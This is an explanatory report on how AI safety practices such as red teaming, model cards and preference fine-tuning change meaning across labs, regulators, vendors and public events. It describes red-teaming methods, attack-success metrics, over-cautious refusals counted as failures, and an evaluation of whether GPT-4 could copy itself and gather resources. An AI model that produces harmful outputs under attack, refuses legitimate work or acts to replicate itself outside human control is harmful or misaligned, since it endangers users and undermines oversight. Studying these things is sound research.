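# How AI safety practices change meaning across organizations, and how to trace the change over time

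## What it means for a safety practice to change meaning

AI safety practices are the recognised methods organizations use to look for, reduce and report the harms that artificial intelligence systems may cause. Each practice has its own tools, people who usually carry it out, and an expected output. Three of the best known are red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures; the model card, a structured document about a trained model; and preference-based fine-tuning, which trains a model further on judgements about which of its answers are better. Researchers developed or adapted all three for particular problems. Regulators, standards bodies, commercial vendors and the organizers of public events later adopted them. The names mostly stayed the same, but the work involved often changed. Explaining such changes is a task for science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific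 study of how people make, use and alter scientific knowledge and technologies.

### Two jobs called red teaming

In 2013, US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, based its plans on the assumptions that Afghan security forces would keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended and that the Assad government in Syria would soon collapse. The command's own red team challenged both assumptions. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls serving on that team and watching planners acknowledge the alternatives, then struggle to fit them into formal plans. Planners had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, and nothing required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers.

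Some years later, researchers at the AI laboratory Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers prompted a chatbot to try to get harmful replies, then assessed the replies for harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites the exercise as part of a wider shift of this work from company employees to outside workers.

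Both jobs are called red teaming, a term that passed from the military through cybersecurity to AI. In both, someone takes an opponent's stance to find a failure before it does damage, but they have little else in common. Military usage also varies, so there is no fixed military meaning from which the AI usage departed. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) notes that US Air Force doctrine has red teams represent the enemy, and argues that the Army should use them to test its own planning throughout.

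### The three practices

In AI, red teaming most often means prompting a model to produce output that its developer does not want. Users may get hateful or false replies from a chatbot, on purpose or by accident, so the red team tries to produce such replies first and records where the safeguards failed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming.

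A model card describes a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. Researchers proposed the format in 2019 because someone who gets a finished model cannot easily tell what it is suitable for. Developers usually publish a related document, the system card, when they release a model or product. It covers testing, risks and safeguards.

In preference-based fine-tuning, a model gives two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge, usually a person, marks the best one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer. Developers use these scores to train the first model further. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because, for complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge whether an answer is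 good than to write a good one.

### What different organizations want from a practice

Laboratories test their products to find failures before users do, but they also have commercial reasons. Gillespie and colleagues point to business customers who want chatbots that do not make things up, and suggest that the first company to tame its products could capture the market. Testing also reassures investors and the public. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that red teaming and RLHF help companies project an image of safe and socially responsible innovation.

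Regulators want assurance about systems they did not build. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required developers of high-risk models to report the results of red-team tests to the government. Standards bodies want procedures that many organizations can apply in the same way.

Vendors, the companies that sell testing, documentation tools or human feedback, have a financial interest in how safety practices are defined, because a definition can create demand for their services. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for example, recommends specifications for top-tier red teaming. Its conflict-of-interest statement discloses that three of its writers work for Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming to laboratories and governments, and that the recommendation could enlarge the firm's market. This conflict does not make the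 recommendation wrong.

Public red-teaming events aim for breadth. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers prompted large language models for harmful content, and the organizers lowered the technical barriers so that novices and even children could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies coverage, a full view of the ways a system could cause harm, as the main objective of AI red teaming. The case for public events is that a small group of specialists with similar backgrounds is unlikely to achieve such coverage.

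### Five questions

In this report, the meaning of a safety practice is the set of answers to five questions: what is examined or changed, who does the work, what counts as a result, who receives it, and what follows from it. The list is a working tool for comparing these very different cases, and other lists are possible.

The table applies it to the two red teams. The entry on military personnel also draws on the *Red Team Handbook*, the manual of UFMCS, the US Army's former red-team school. The handbook describes skilled practitioners who normally work under a charter from an organization's leadership.

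| Question | Central Command's red team, 2013 | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined or changed? | The command's own plans and the assumptions beneath them | A chatbot's replies |
| Who does the work? | An in-house team; by Army teaching, trained and chartered | Several hundred untrained crowdworkers |
| What counts as a result? | A doubtful assumption, with an alternative scenario | A harmful reply, assessed by the worker who obtained it |
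| Who receives it? | Planners, with no guarantee that it reaches the commander | The laboratory's researchers |
| What follows from it? | Little, for want of a process | Changes to the model or its safeguards |

The two exercises differ in every row. On the fifth question the crowdworkers arguably did better, because a laboratory can retrain a model on what they found, whereas Central Command had no ready way to act on a challenge to its assumptions. The comparison therefore doesn't support the view that a serious military discipline simply decayed into a shallow commercial one.

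The answers also take more care to establish than job titles suggest. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. One of them oversaw an AI system that writes comments under posts on a large social media platform. Each member of his team watched for an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists, so a team that was officially examining an AI system in practice examined whatever matched its keywords.

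### Three kinds of change

A practice can change its form while its purpose stays the same. Testers who once wrote every prompt by hand may start using software that generates attacks, or a library of templates. If the aim is still to find harmful replies so that developers can fix them, the answer about who does the work changes, but the answers to the first and last questions do not. Such changes are easy to see and can matter a good deal, since software may miss what a person would notice, but they do not by themselves show that the organization wants something different.

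A practice's purpose can also change while its form stays the same, which is harder to detect because the prompts, logs and reports look as they did before. In an interview reported by Ren and colleagues, a tester at an outsourcing firm described how his team got a system to fabricate news of weather disasters, with entertaining touches added. Managers who reviewed the output thought it might work as social media promotion. Later they angrily ordered the attacks to stop because, in the tester's account, they wanted the defending side to win. The technique stayed the same, but its output went from evidence of a flaw to possible advertising and then to an embarrassment. A single interview cannot establish how common this is, but it shows why a researcher has to ask who receives a result and what they do with it.

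The first sign of such a shift is often a change in what counts as a result. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written by staff at the vendor Scale AI, counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Anthropic's crowdworkers were looking only for harmful replies. Once over-cautious replies count too, red teaming measures whether a product is useful as well as whether it is dangerous.

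In the remaining case, only the name changes, and people attach a new label to existing work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this happened with AI red teaming. In cybersecurity, Khlaaf writes, a red-team exercise tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI researchers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model, which does not measure a defender's readiness. The AI practice is closer to boundary or stress testing, an established technique that feeds a system extreme inputs to expose unknown failures.

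*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. But this is largely a proposal for how the two groups should see themselves, since the paper also cites a review which found that they mostly work apart, with separate researchers and conferences. Khlaaf's description of the work and this proposal for its future could both be right.

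### Why the words are unstable

Some of the instability lies in the vocabulary. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment", the usual word for making AI systems behave as people want, works as an empty signifier. This is the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a term that rallies different groups because nobody has fixed what it refers to. Almost anyone can favour AI that is aligned with human values, but Kirk and colleagues list writers who take the word to mean alignment with people's wants, intentions, stated preferences, idealised preferences or goals, and these can conflict. They also connect the term's emptiness to power, because a group that supplies its own definition can present it as everyone's.

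To fine-tune a model on a vague term, someone has to decide what the judges will compare and how freely they may interpret it. Kirk and colleagues separate these two decisions. What the judges compare may be broad ("which answer is better?") or specific ("which answer is more honest?"). Its definition may be prescriptive, with detailed guidelines for all judges to follow, or descriptive, with each judge free to interpret the term. Google researchers, for example, defined "safety" for one chatbot by objectives drawn from their company's AI principles, an approach that is both specific and prescriptive. Other projects named harmlessness as a target and let the judges decide what it covered.

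Whether the rules given to judges are prescriptive or descriptive changes what their comparisons are evidence of. Prescriptive rules treat a judge's disagreement with the majority as an error to be averaged out, while descriptive rules treat it as a finding about how people differ. Kirk and colleagues point out that one early paper takes both views within a single page, calling the evaluation of summaries subjective but also treating disagreement as noise. Two laboratories can therefore collect the same clicks and both call the work alignment, yet measure different things.

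Khlaaf finds a more specific confusion in the word "safety". Engineers of aircraft, railways and other critical systems distinguish a system requirement, which states what the system should do to satisfy its stakeholders, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm the system may do to its surroundings. For a self-driving car, taking the correct lane before a turn is a system requirement. A car could do this every time and still cause crashes, so a matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

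Khlaaf classifies alignment with human values as a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. In this analysis, AI developers who treat alignment as safety equate safety with a system doing what its designers intended, whereas safety engineers ask what harm it may cause even when it does exactly that. On this view, preference-based fine-tuning may bring a chatbot closer to its specification, but someone must still assess its hazards separately.

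Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that harm should be the test, but they resist treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the one that guides their decisions. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but still treat work on bias as marginal. Anyone who studies a practice by asking practitioners to define it faces the same gap between definitions and decisions, which is a reason to ask who received the last report and what happened next.

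Some researchers defend loose terms. STS work on boundary objects, which *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) draws on, found that groups can cooperate without consensus around something stable enough to share and flexible enough for each to use in its own way. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) observes that engineers, lawyers and managers may all work on one AI system, but engineers see it as something to build, lawyers as something to assess, and managers as something to run. Forcing a single definition on them might stop the work. Gekker and colleagues want a shared glossary for AI security but warn that standardizing too early can suppress useful differences.

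The defence holds only if the parties know that they differ. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) describes a "counterfeit" version, in which each group believes that the other reads the term as it does. For example, a developer might say that a model "has been red-teamed" and mean that crowdworkers prompted it for a week, while a regulator pictures a sustained attack by experts. Loose wording does little harm when people are organizing a meeting or a research programme, but it becomes risky when one party relies on the word as evidence.

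### Differences between places and changes over time

Evidence that a practice varies is not enough to show that it has changed. A snapshot study covers one moment, while a longitudinal study observes the same thing at several dates. Either kind can be single-site or multi-site, which gives four designs. A multi-site study covers several connected places, such as a laboratory and the vendor it hires, and the links between them.

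| | One site | Several connected sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One moment** | Snapshot of one site: a month of fieldwork with one laboratory's red team | Multi-site snapshot: the interviews by Ren and colleagues |
| **Several dates** | Longitudinal study of one site: a laboratory's published documents compared year by year | Longitudinal multi-site study: red teaming followed through a laboratory, a regulator, a vendor and a public event over several years |

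In the interviews in China, two testers at outsourcing firms described red teaming as a security job in which they imitate hackers and look for technical flaws. People employed by technology companies described more interpretive work, concerned with how systems and users respond. This is good evidence of a difference, though from very few people. But a snapshot of several sites doesn't show how the difference arose. The work may have narrowed when companies began to contract it out, or the outsourcing firms may have come from cybersecurity and always worked this way, in which case nothing changed. Asking participants about the past would not have helped much, since more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

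A researcher who followed one laboratory for years would see its practices change, but couldn't tell whether the laboratory had invented the new way of working or copied it from a regulator's form or a vendor's template. Telling which happened would require a study of several connected sites at several dates. No full-scale study of that kind appears to exist for AI safety practices. Access is one obstacle, as Gillespie and colleagues note that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Researchers have to piece the history together from dated documents, interviews, laboratories' own papers and legal texts, which requires more inference than direct observation would.

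## How a study follows a practice across organizations and years

Ethnography is the study of people through long first-hand observation, traditionally in one place. Staying in one place works well for studying a village or a workshop, but less well for migration or the trade in a commodity, which happen in many places at once. *Ethnography in/of the World System* (Marcus, 1995) described a newer kind of fieldwork, multi-sited ethnography, in which the researcher follows a person, an object or an idea from site to site.

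The links between the sites matter more than their number. Boccagni (2019), in *Multi-Sited Ethnography*, points out that Marcus stressed these links, although most people who now use the term mean only that they worked in more than one place. Marcus expected a researcher to spend time at each site and to state what connects them. For a safety practice, the connection might be a contract, a reporting form or an employee who changes jobs. Interviewing testers at four unrelated companies doesn't follow a practice from one site to another. The researcher must also check that something passes along the link, since Boccagni warns that movement between sites is often patchier than people imagine. Marcus also allowed researchers to study a single, well-chosen site as the hub of a wider network. A vendor that tests models for several laboratories could be such a hub.

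The sociologist Christine Hine argued for this approach in STS in 2007. STS researchers had become known for laboratory ethnographies, which typically lasted a few months. According to *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology* (Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, 2019), Hine held that an adequate account of a technology must cover the range of places where it evolves, and perhaps the links between them.

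### Findings that depended on where and when researchers looked

In 1991 the sociologist Steve Woolgar published a study of how designers talked about and acted towards their imagined users. He concluded that designers "configure" the user, meaning that they decide who the user will be and set limits on what that person is likely to do. Many STS researchers adopted both the concept and the method of observing one setting intensively. In *Reconfiguring the user*, Mackay and colleagues (2000) ethnographically studied Rapid Application Development, a way of building software that involves users throughout. They found that designers did configure users, but that users and the designers' own organizations also configured the designers.

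Hyysalo and colleagues attribute the difference to research design, because Woolgar saw only part of the design phase, whereas Mackay's team also observed implementation and use. This is plausible, but the two studies also had different subjects. *Users as Contextual Features of Software Product Development and Testing* notes that Mackay's team studied the rapid prototyping of bespoke software. A method that involves users gives them more influence for a researcher to observe. Only a study that applied both research designs to the same product could separate the two explanations. Later research supports the broader picture. Hyysalo and colleagues report that, across some twenty long-term studies, designers rarely managed to configure their users mechanically, and often also coaxed users, watched their reactions and brought their preferences into the design.

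Research on business software shows how early findings can differ from later outcomes. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems handle transactions across an organization, from purchasing to payroll. Researchers who studied early installations found that the standard software fitted poorly with the way each firm worked, and many concluded that ERP was expensive and undesirable. Most of the largest British, European and American corporations later adopted it, and Pollock and Williams (2010), in *E-infrastructures*, ask how the early accounts can explain this. Looking back on their own research programme, they found that claims in earlier studies were almost the reverse of the eventual outcome.

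In *Beyond the ERP Implementation Study*, Williams and Pollock (2009) looked at an online bibliography of 600 articles on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and found that more than 95% dealt with implementation and closely related topics. Fieldwork for such studies usually lasted a few months, or at most a year or two. Other research suggested that the benefits of ERP took years to appear, so researchers tended to "leave too soon" to observe them. Williams and Pollock followed one ERP module for more than a decade.

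The early researchers may have described the first years accurately in the firms they visited, even though resource-planning systems were later widely adopted. *Diffusion in the Face of Failure* finds that these systems often failed in the organizations that installed them but kept spreading. The researchers' mistake was to treat their description as a forecast. A study of a regulator's first year of red-team reports would carry the same risk.

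Comparing places and comparing dates also tend to produce different findings. Both findings could be true, but neither comparison alone would reveal both. In the 1980s Williams and a colleague compared two firms in the English West Midlands that used the same computer-controlled machine tools to make similar aerospace parts. In one firm the machine operators wrote the programs, and in the other technicians did. This comparison highlighted how much freedom each firm had. Pollock and Williams note that a historian who compared those workplaces with today's would instead notice how much they had all changed in the same direction.

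### The biographies framework

The "biographies of artifacts and practices" framework, set out by Hyysalo and colleagues, grew from research that began in Edinburgh and Helsinki in the 1990s. The biography metaphor comes from the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff, who proposed in 1986 that an object passes through different states as the social relations around it change. Researchers have since applied the framework to subjects including hospital software, Arctic vehicles and the submarines of South American drug smugglers.

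Hyysalo and colleagues list eight markers, which they regard as minimum criteria and not as a definition. In plain words, a study should:

1. Reach far enough in space and time to cover the places and periods in which the change happens.
2. Treat the people and organizations involved as a connected group, each with its own reasons for acting, and look beyond their effects on the technology.
3. Look closely at the points where they meet and affect each other.
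4. Work at several scales, from a single event to the history of an industry.
5. Look for slow and fast changes within the same event, instead of treating the slow ones as a fixed background.
6. Attend to the material form of the thing, since a large software system, a physical device and a service develop differently.
7. Give a balanced account of everyone involved, without assuming that designers make the key decisions.
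8. Explain in detail how change happens, instead of settling for a general phrase such as "mutual shaping".

A researcher studying red teaming would have to adapt the sixth marker, because a practice has no single material form. They could examine the prompts, attack software, scoring forms and logs that testers use.

Looking for meeting points makes the framework workable, because nobody can observe everything. Researchers first map the organizations involved, then use the map to choose a few places for close observation. At user-group meetings for the ERP module, Williams and Pollock watched the supplier sound out ideas with customers and later drop some of them. They also saw one customer work with the supplier to develop a new interface for the customer's own site, which the supplier then sold as part of its global product. Only an observer who followed the interface from customer to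 supplier could see a local improvement become a product feature. This change is a step in what Williams and Pollock call generification, the reworking of a local solution for general sale.

The initial map of sites can also be wrong. One researcher in this tradition was studying how software user groups contribute to innovation when she found that the important developments had left the subgroups she had chosen. She moved her fieldwork until she had traced where they went. If she had kept to a fixed list of sites, she would have recorded a decline.

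### Several clocks and several grain sizes

Any event belongs to several histories at once. In an afternoon of red teaming, testers complete part of an assignment, gain experience, and add to the habits of their team and of a young profession. Hyysalo's work on health technology, which Williams and Pollock summarize, distinguishes three time scales. The shortest covers one innovation and the people and organizations connected to it. The middle one covers the relationship between a technical field and a social practice, which can stay stable for years or decades. The longest covers how industrial countries generally organize design and use. In red teaming, these might correspond to one laboratory's testing programme, the relationship between AI testing and regulation, and the general habit of letting companies test their own products.

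Grain size means how finely the data divide events. Coarse data show the trend and fine data show the confusion that participants felt at the time, but neither shows both. Hyysalo and colleagues illustrate what a study can miss at a single grain size with the example of "innofusion", James Fleck's term for innovation that continues while a technology spreads. Fleck saw it in the 1980s in industrial robots, which were supposedly ready for general use but needed further development in customers' factories. For years scholars treated this as a peculiarity of robotics, because specialists in innovation worked with data too coarse to show it and most STS researchers stayed at single sites. Once researchers followed products in detail across many sites, they found innofusion in multimedia, health care and home heating.

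### Ways to extend a study

A biography usually starts as an ordinary study of one setting, and researchers extend it as they learn more. Hyysalo and colleagues describe three ways to extend it. Researchers can cover a longer period, either by returning later or by working backwards through historical records, which lets them test whether earlier findings still hold. They can examine one link more closely, usually the one between developers and users, with parallel studies on timescales from minutes of activity to years of development. Or they can add organizations they learned about through the earlier work.

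Extending a study to more organizations tends to change its research question. Pollock and Williams first studied the problems of installing ERP, then the relationship between software developers and users, and eventually Gartner and other industry analysts, whose assessments guide software buyers. Their work became a series of connected studies rather than one large project with a fixed plan.

### What each kind of data distorts

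Fieldwork lets a researcher watch people work, including the parts of the job they take for granted and would never mention. It is slow, and Hyysalo and colleagues warn that it tempts researchers to exaggerate the importance of whatever they happened to see. People may also put on a show for a newcomer, though this tends to lessen over a longer study.

Interviews are more focused, but people use them to justify themselves. Developers may describe what they hope a technology will do as if it already did it, and users know their own workplace well but may know little about others. Pollock and Williams note that once an organization has decided to adopt a system, its members want to justify the decision, and their later accounts can leave out earlier doubts.

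Dated documents protect against hindsight because people wrote them at the time, but they tend to hide uncertainty, and organizations write public ones with an audience in mind. Comparing two versions of a laboratory's safety framework can show when a commitment changed, but not whether the staff changed their work.

Change logs, the automatic records of edits to a product, give exact dates but seldom reasons. Email may supply them. Pollock had unrestricted access to one key informant's messages over a long period and could follow dealings between organizations as they developed, though only those that reached that person's inbox. For research on home heating, Hyysalo's team analysed half a million posts from internet forums, which leave out everyone who never posted. Because these sources have different gaps, researchers check them against each other. They also move back and forth between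 an overall narrative and close analysis of particular episodes.

### A protocol for red teaming

A hypothetical study would trace red teaming through a laboratory, a regulator, a vendor and a public event in 2023, 2025 and 2027. The researchers would choose sites with known links. For example, the laboratory might hire the vendor, submit results to the regulator and lend a model to the event.

Researchers would then need to track both the term "red teaming" and the work it describes. If they searched only for the term, they would miss the work whenever someone renamed it, and if they followed only the work, they would miss new activities given the same name.

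At each date, the researchers would collect the same kinds of document from each site: the laboratory's instructions to testers and its published results, the regulator's definition and reporting form, the vendor's contract and report template, and the event's rules and scoring system. Interviews would help fill gaps. The researchers could also observe the work directly in 2027, but not for 2023. If they compared observations from 2027 with documents from 2023, they might mistake a difference between types of evidence for a change in the practice. They should therefore use documents to compare the two dates, and use fieldwork to check how closely the 2027 documents match the work.

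Two coders would separately answer the five questions that define a practice's meaning for every site and date. With four sites and three dates, each would give 60 answers. Each answer needs a dated source, and where evidence is missing, the coders should record that instead of assuming that nothing changed. Before they start, they should write down what will count as a change. The table gives sample rules for the laboratory.

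| Question | Evidence of change | Evidence of stability |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined or changed? | Testers move from the model alone to the finished product with its safeguards | Testers examine a newer model in the same way |
| Who does the work? | Contractors or software replace trained staff | New staff fill the same roles |
| What counts as a result? | Refusing a legitimate request becomes a failure | Testers find more failures under the same rule |
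| Who receives it? | The regulator gets findings that once went only to engineers | The same engineers get a redesigned report |
| What follows from it? | Findings that once led to retraining now only accompany a release | Serious findings still lead to retraining |

The coders should read the five answers together. If the answer about who does the work changes, the practice may have changed only in form. New answers about who receives the findings and what follows from them suggest that its purpose has changed. The clearest evidence of stability would be the same five answers for each site at all three dates, despite new tools and wording, even if the four sites differ from one another.

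The third date helps separate a lasting change from a temporary one. Suppose the laboratory sends its results to the regulator in 2025 but not in 2023 or 2027. A study that ended in 2025 would report a new recipient, and a study that compared only 2023 with 2027 would report no change.

Dates also help show who influenced whom, but they aren't enough on their own. Suppose the vendor's contract counts refusals of legitimate requests as failures in 2023, the laboratory adopts the same rule in 2025, and the regulator's form includes it in 2027. The rule may have spread from the vendor, or all three may have responded separately to complaints about over-cautious chatbots. To tell which happened, the researchers need evidence of a connection between the organizations, such as a draft that contains the vendor's wording or an employee who took the template to a new job. Without such evidence, they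 can report only the order in which the organizations adopted the rule.

Few researchers could start with all four sites. Pollock and Williams think a full biography needs at least a team, and perhaps a whole research community. But smaller versions are feasible. Williams, Hyysalo and Pollock (2016) convened a conference track that included a study of the online teenage community Habbo Hotel, with data from developers and users between 2003 and 2010. The track also included a doctoral project on a British copyright-licensing initiative, based on twenty months of research in the UK and shorter studies in South East Asia. A doctoral student interested in red teaming could begin with the contract between a laboratory and its vendor, where the two sides may have to agree in writing on what counts as a result.

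## Red teaming inside AI laboratories

### War games, staff critics and intruders

Red teams take their name from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran military simulations for the US government in which the blue team played the United States and the red team the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites histories that date the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

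A different kind of military red team grew out of intelligence failures. After Arab armies surprised Israel in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. The US Department of Defense created formal red-team units after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Army opened a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth. The school taught officers and officials to question assumptions, consider other perspectives and bring contrary views into planning. Its handbook treats red teaming as critical thinking about one's own plans. Central Command's 2013 red team worked in this tradition.

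In cybersecurity, red teaming again meant imitating an enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. Later teams also tried to get into buildings and trick employees. Feffer and colleagues distinguish red teaming, which models an adversary and maps a system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, from penetration testing, in which experts look for ways into a computer system. They also repeat an older warning that red teaming is not an audit, because people who think they are being audited may share less about their weaknesses.

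### The proposal to bring red teaming to AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposed red teaming as one way for AI developers to back up their claims about safety. Developers often fail to foresee how a system could go wrong or be misused, and outsiders may find it easier to think like an attacker. The paper defines a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. This definition covers both the Army's staff critics and cybersecurity teams that break into systems.

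A growing number of laboratories already had red teams, but few AI developers had experience with threat modelling, the systematic study of who might attack a system and how. The report recommended that developers run red teaming exercises and share their tools and methods. It also suggested a community of professional red teamers drawn from several organizations. Such a community could spot attacks that work against many systems, spread the cost so that smaller developers could take part, and share information about incidents. The report did not settle how to protect each company's secrets. A footnote added that close collaboration might make everyone's methods too similar and create a false sense of security.

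### Crowdworkers at Anthropic

Anthropic's red-teaming study still asked participants to act as attackers, but it relied on crowdworkers rather than professionals. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker held open-ended conversations with a chatbot, with only a short list of example topics as guidance. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

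Showing workers two replies gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad one. It also produced thousands of comparisons, which the researchers used to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness. They used the preference model to build two of the safety measures they were testing. Of the 38,961 attacks in the dataset, 17,739 targeted the one model whose replies supplied this training data. Red teaming was therefore a way to produce training data as well as to measure safety.

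The workers did not know which of four types of model they were attacking. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Model type | How it produced replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model followed one sample conversation | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | The model followed 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
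| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model picked the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, apparently because its replies were often evasive |
| RLHF | Researchers trained the prompted model to earn high scores from the preference model | Harder to attack as size increased |

The result for prompting surprised the researchers because their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts had suggested that prompting worked well. People who adapted their attacks found failures that the list had missed.

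The RLHF result is weaker than it looks. Larger RLHF models got better scores from the preference model, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The researchers had trained the RLHF models to do well on the preference model's scores, so they expected good results on that measure.

The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Some workers reused one sentence and changed a word or two, which made sense because they were paid by the task. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, they often disagreed about which had succeeded. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted each attack only as a success or a failure. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code. They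 could not tell whether workers knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to judge a technical answer.

### Experts and GPT-4

According to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022. It eventually engaged more than 50, in fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They tested early versions with few safeguards, then later versions as OpenAI added protections. Their findings led to technical fixes, policy changes and further testing. OpenAI also had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, assess whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

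Experts can miss risks too. The system card acknowledges that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that OpenAI's way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

The card quotes the 2020 definition of red teaming word for word, which is firm evidence that the idea passed from that proposal to OpenAI's testing programme. But the experts examined only one of the three things in the definition, the technical system. In a footnote about this mismatch, OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from stress testing and boundary testing, as Khlaaf does, but admits using "red team" for all three. The company was therefore already aware of the problem Khlaaf raises with the name. It wrote that it was working towards clearer terms to reduce confusion and avoid "false assurances", but kept the label because its collaborators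 already used it.

### How testing became a score

Alongside the experts' work, OpenAI ran a more mechanical test in which staff wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice or help with illegal acts. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers labeled the replies, which let staff quickly compare versions of a model during training.

Many researchers now use a similar procedure and call the whole of it red teaming. They collect prompts in a dataset, run them through a model and pass each answer to an evaluator. The evaluator may be a list of phrases that signal a refusal, a classifier, or another language model with instructions for judging. Anthropic's crowdworker attacks became one of the widely used datasets. The usual result is the attack success rate:

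*attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts*

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported the attack success rate. Only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 40 succeed, an attack success rate of 4%. Those 40 successes might come from two flaws, each found 20 times, or from 30 flaws, 20 of them found once and ten found twice. The table compares the two cases, assuming that developers repair the two most frequent flaws without breaking anything else and then run the same prompts again.

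| | Two flaws | Thirty flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 4% | 4% |
| Rate after two repairs | 0% | 3.6% |
| Flaws found only once | 0 | 20 |
| Estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw | About 0% | About 2% |

The last row uses the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for judging how much a sample has missed. It divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of attempts, here 20 ÷ 1,000. In the second case, if testers keep working the same way, about half of all future successes would come from flaws nobody has seen yet, which the attack success rate does not show.

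The choice of prompts can also change the rate, even if the model stays the same. If testers in the two-flaw case replaced 200 failed prompts with copies of successful ones, and the copies succeeded, the rate would rise from 4% to 24%. A rude joke and usable instructions for a weapon also count equally toward the rate.

Measured success rates also depend on the evaluator. Wan and colleagues gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The success rate for Llama-3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One researcher who labelled the answers by hand found little difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The second classifier had counted many of Llama-3's refusals as successes, mostly replies to requests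 about bombs or weapons. Only the second classifier's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even one evaluator can give different success rates, depending on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Few papers define for themselves what counts as harm. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed a definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted one from earlier work or let the evaluator decide what was harmful.

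### The people who make the datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why researchers borrow so much. It draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, of whom twelve had created their own and ten reused existing ones. The team first approached people whose datasets and papers had the most downloads and citations. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about how people produce and reuse datasets than about daily work inside a company.

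Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that work. The other two treated it as a way to detect offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen tested single prompts, and only three studied longer conversations, in which a harmful purpose may emerge gradually.

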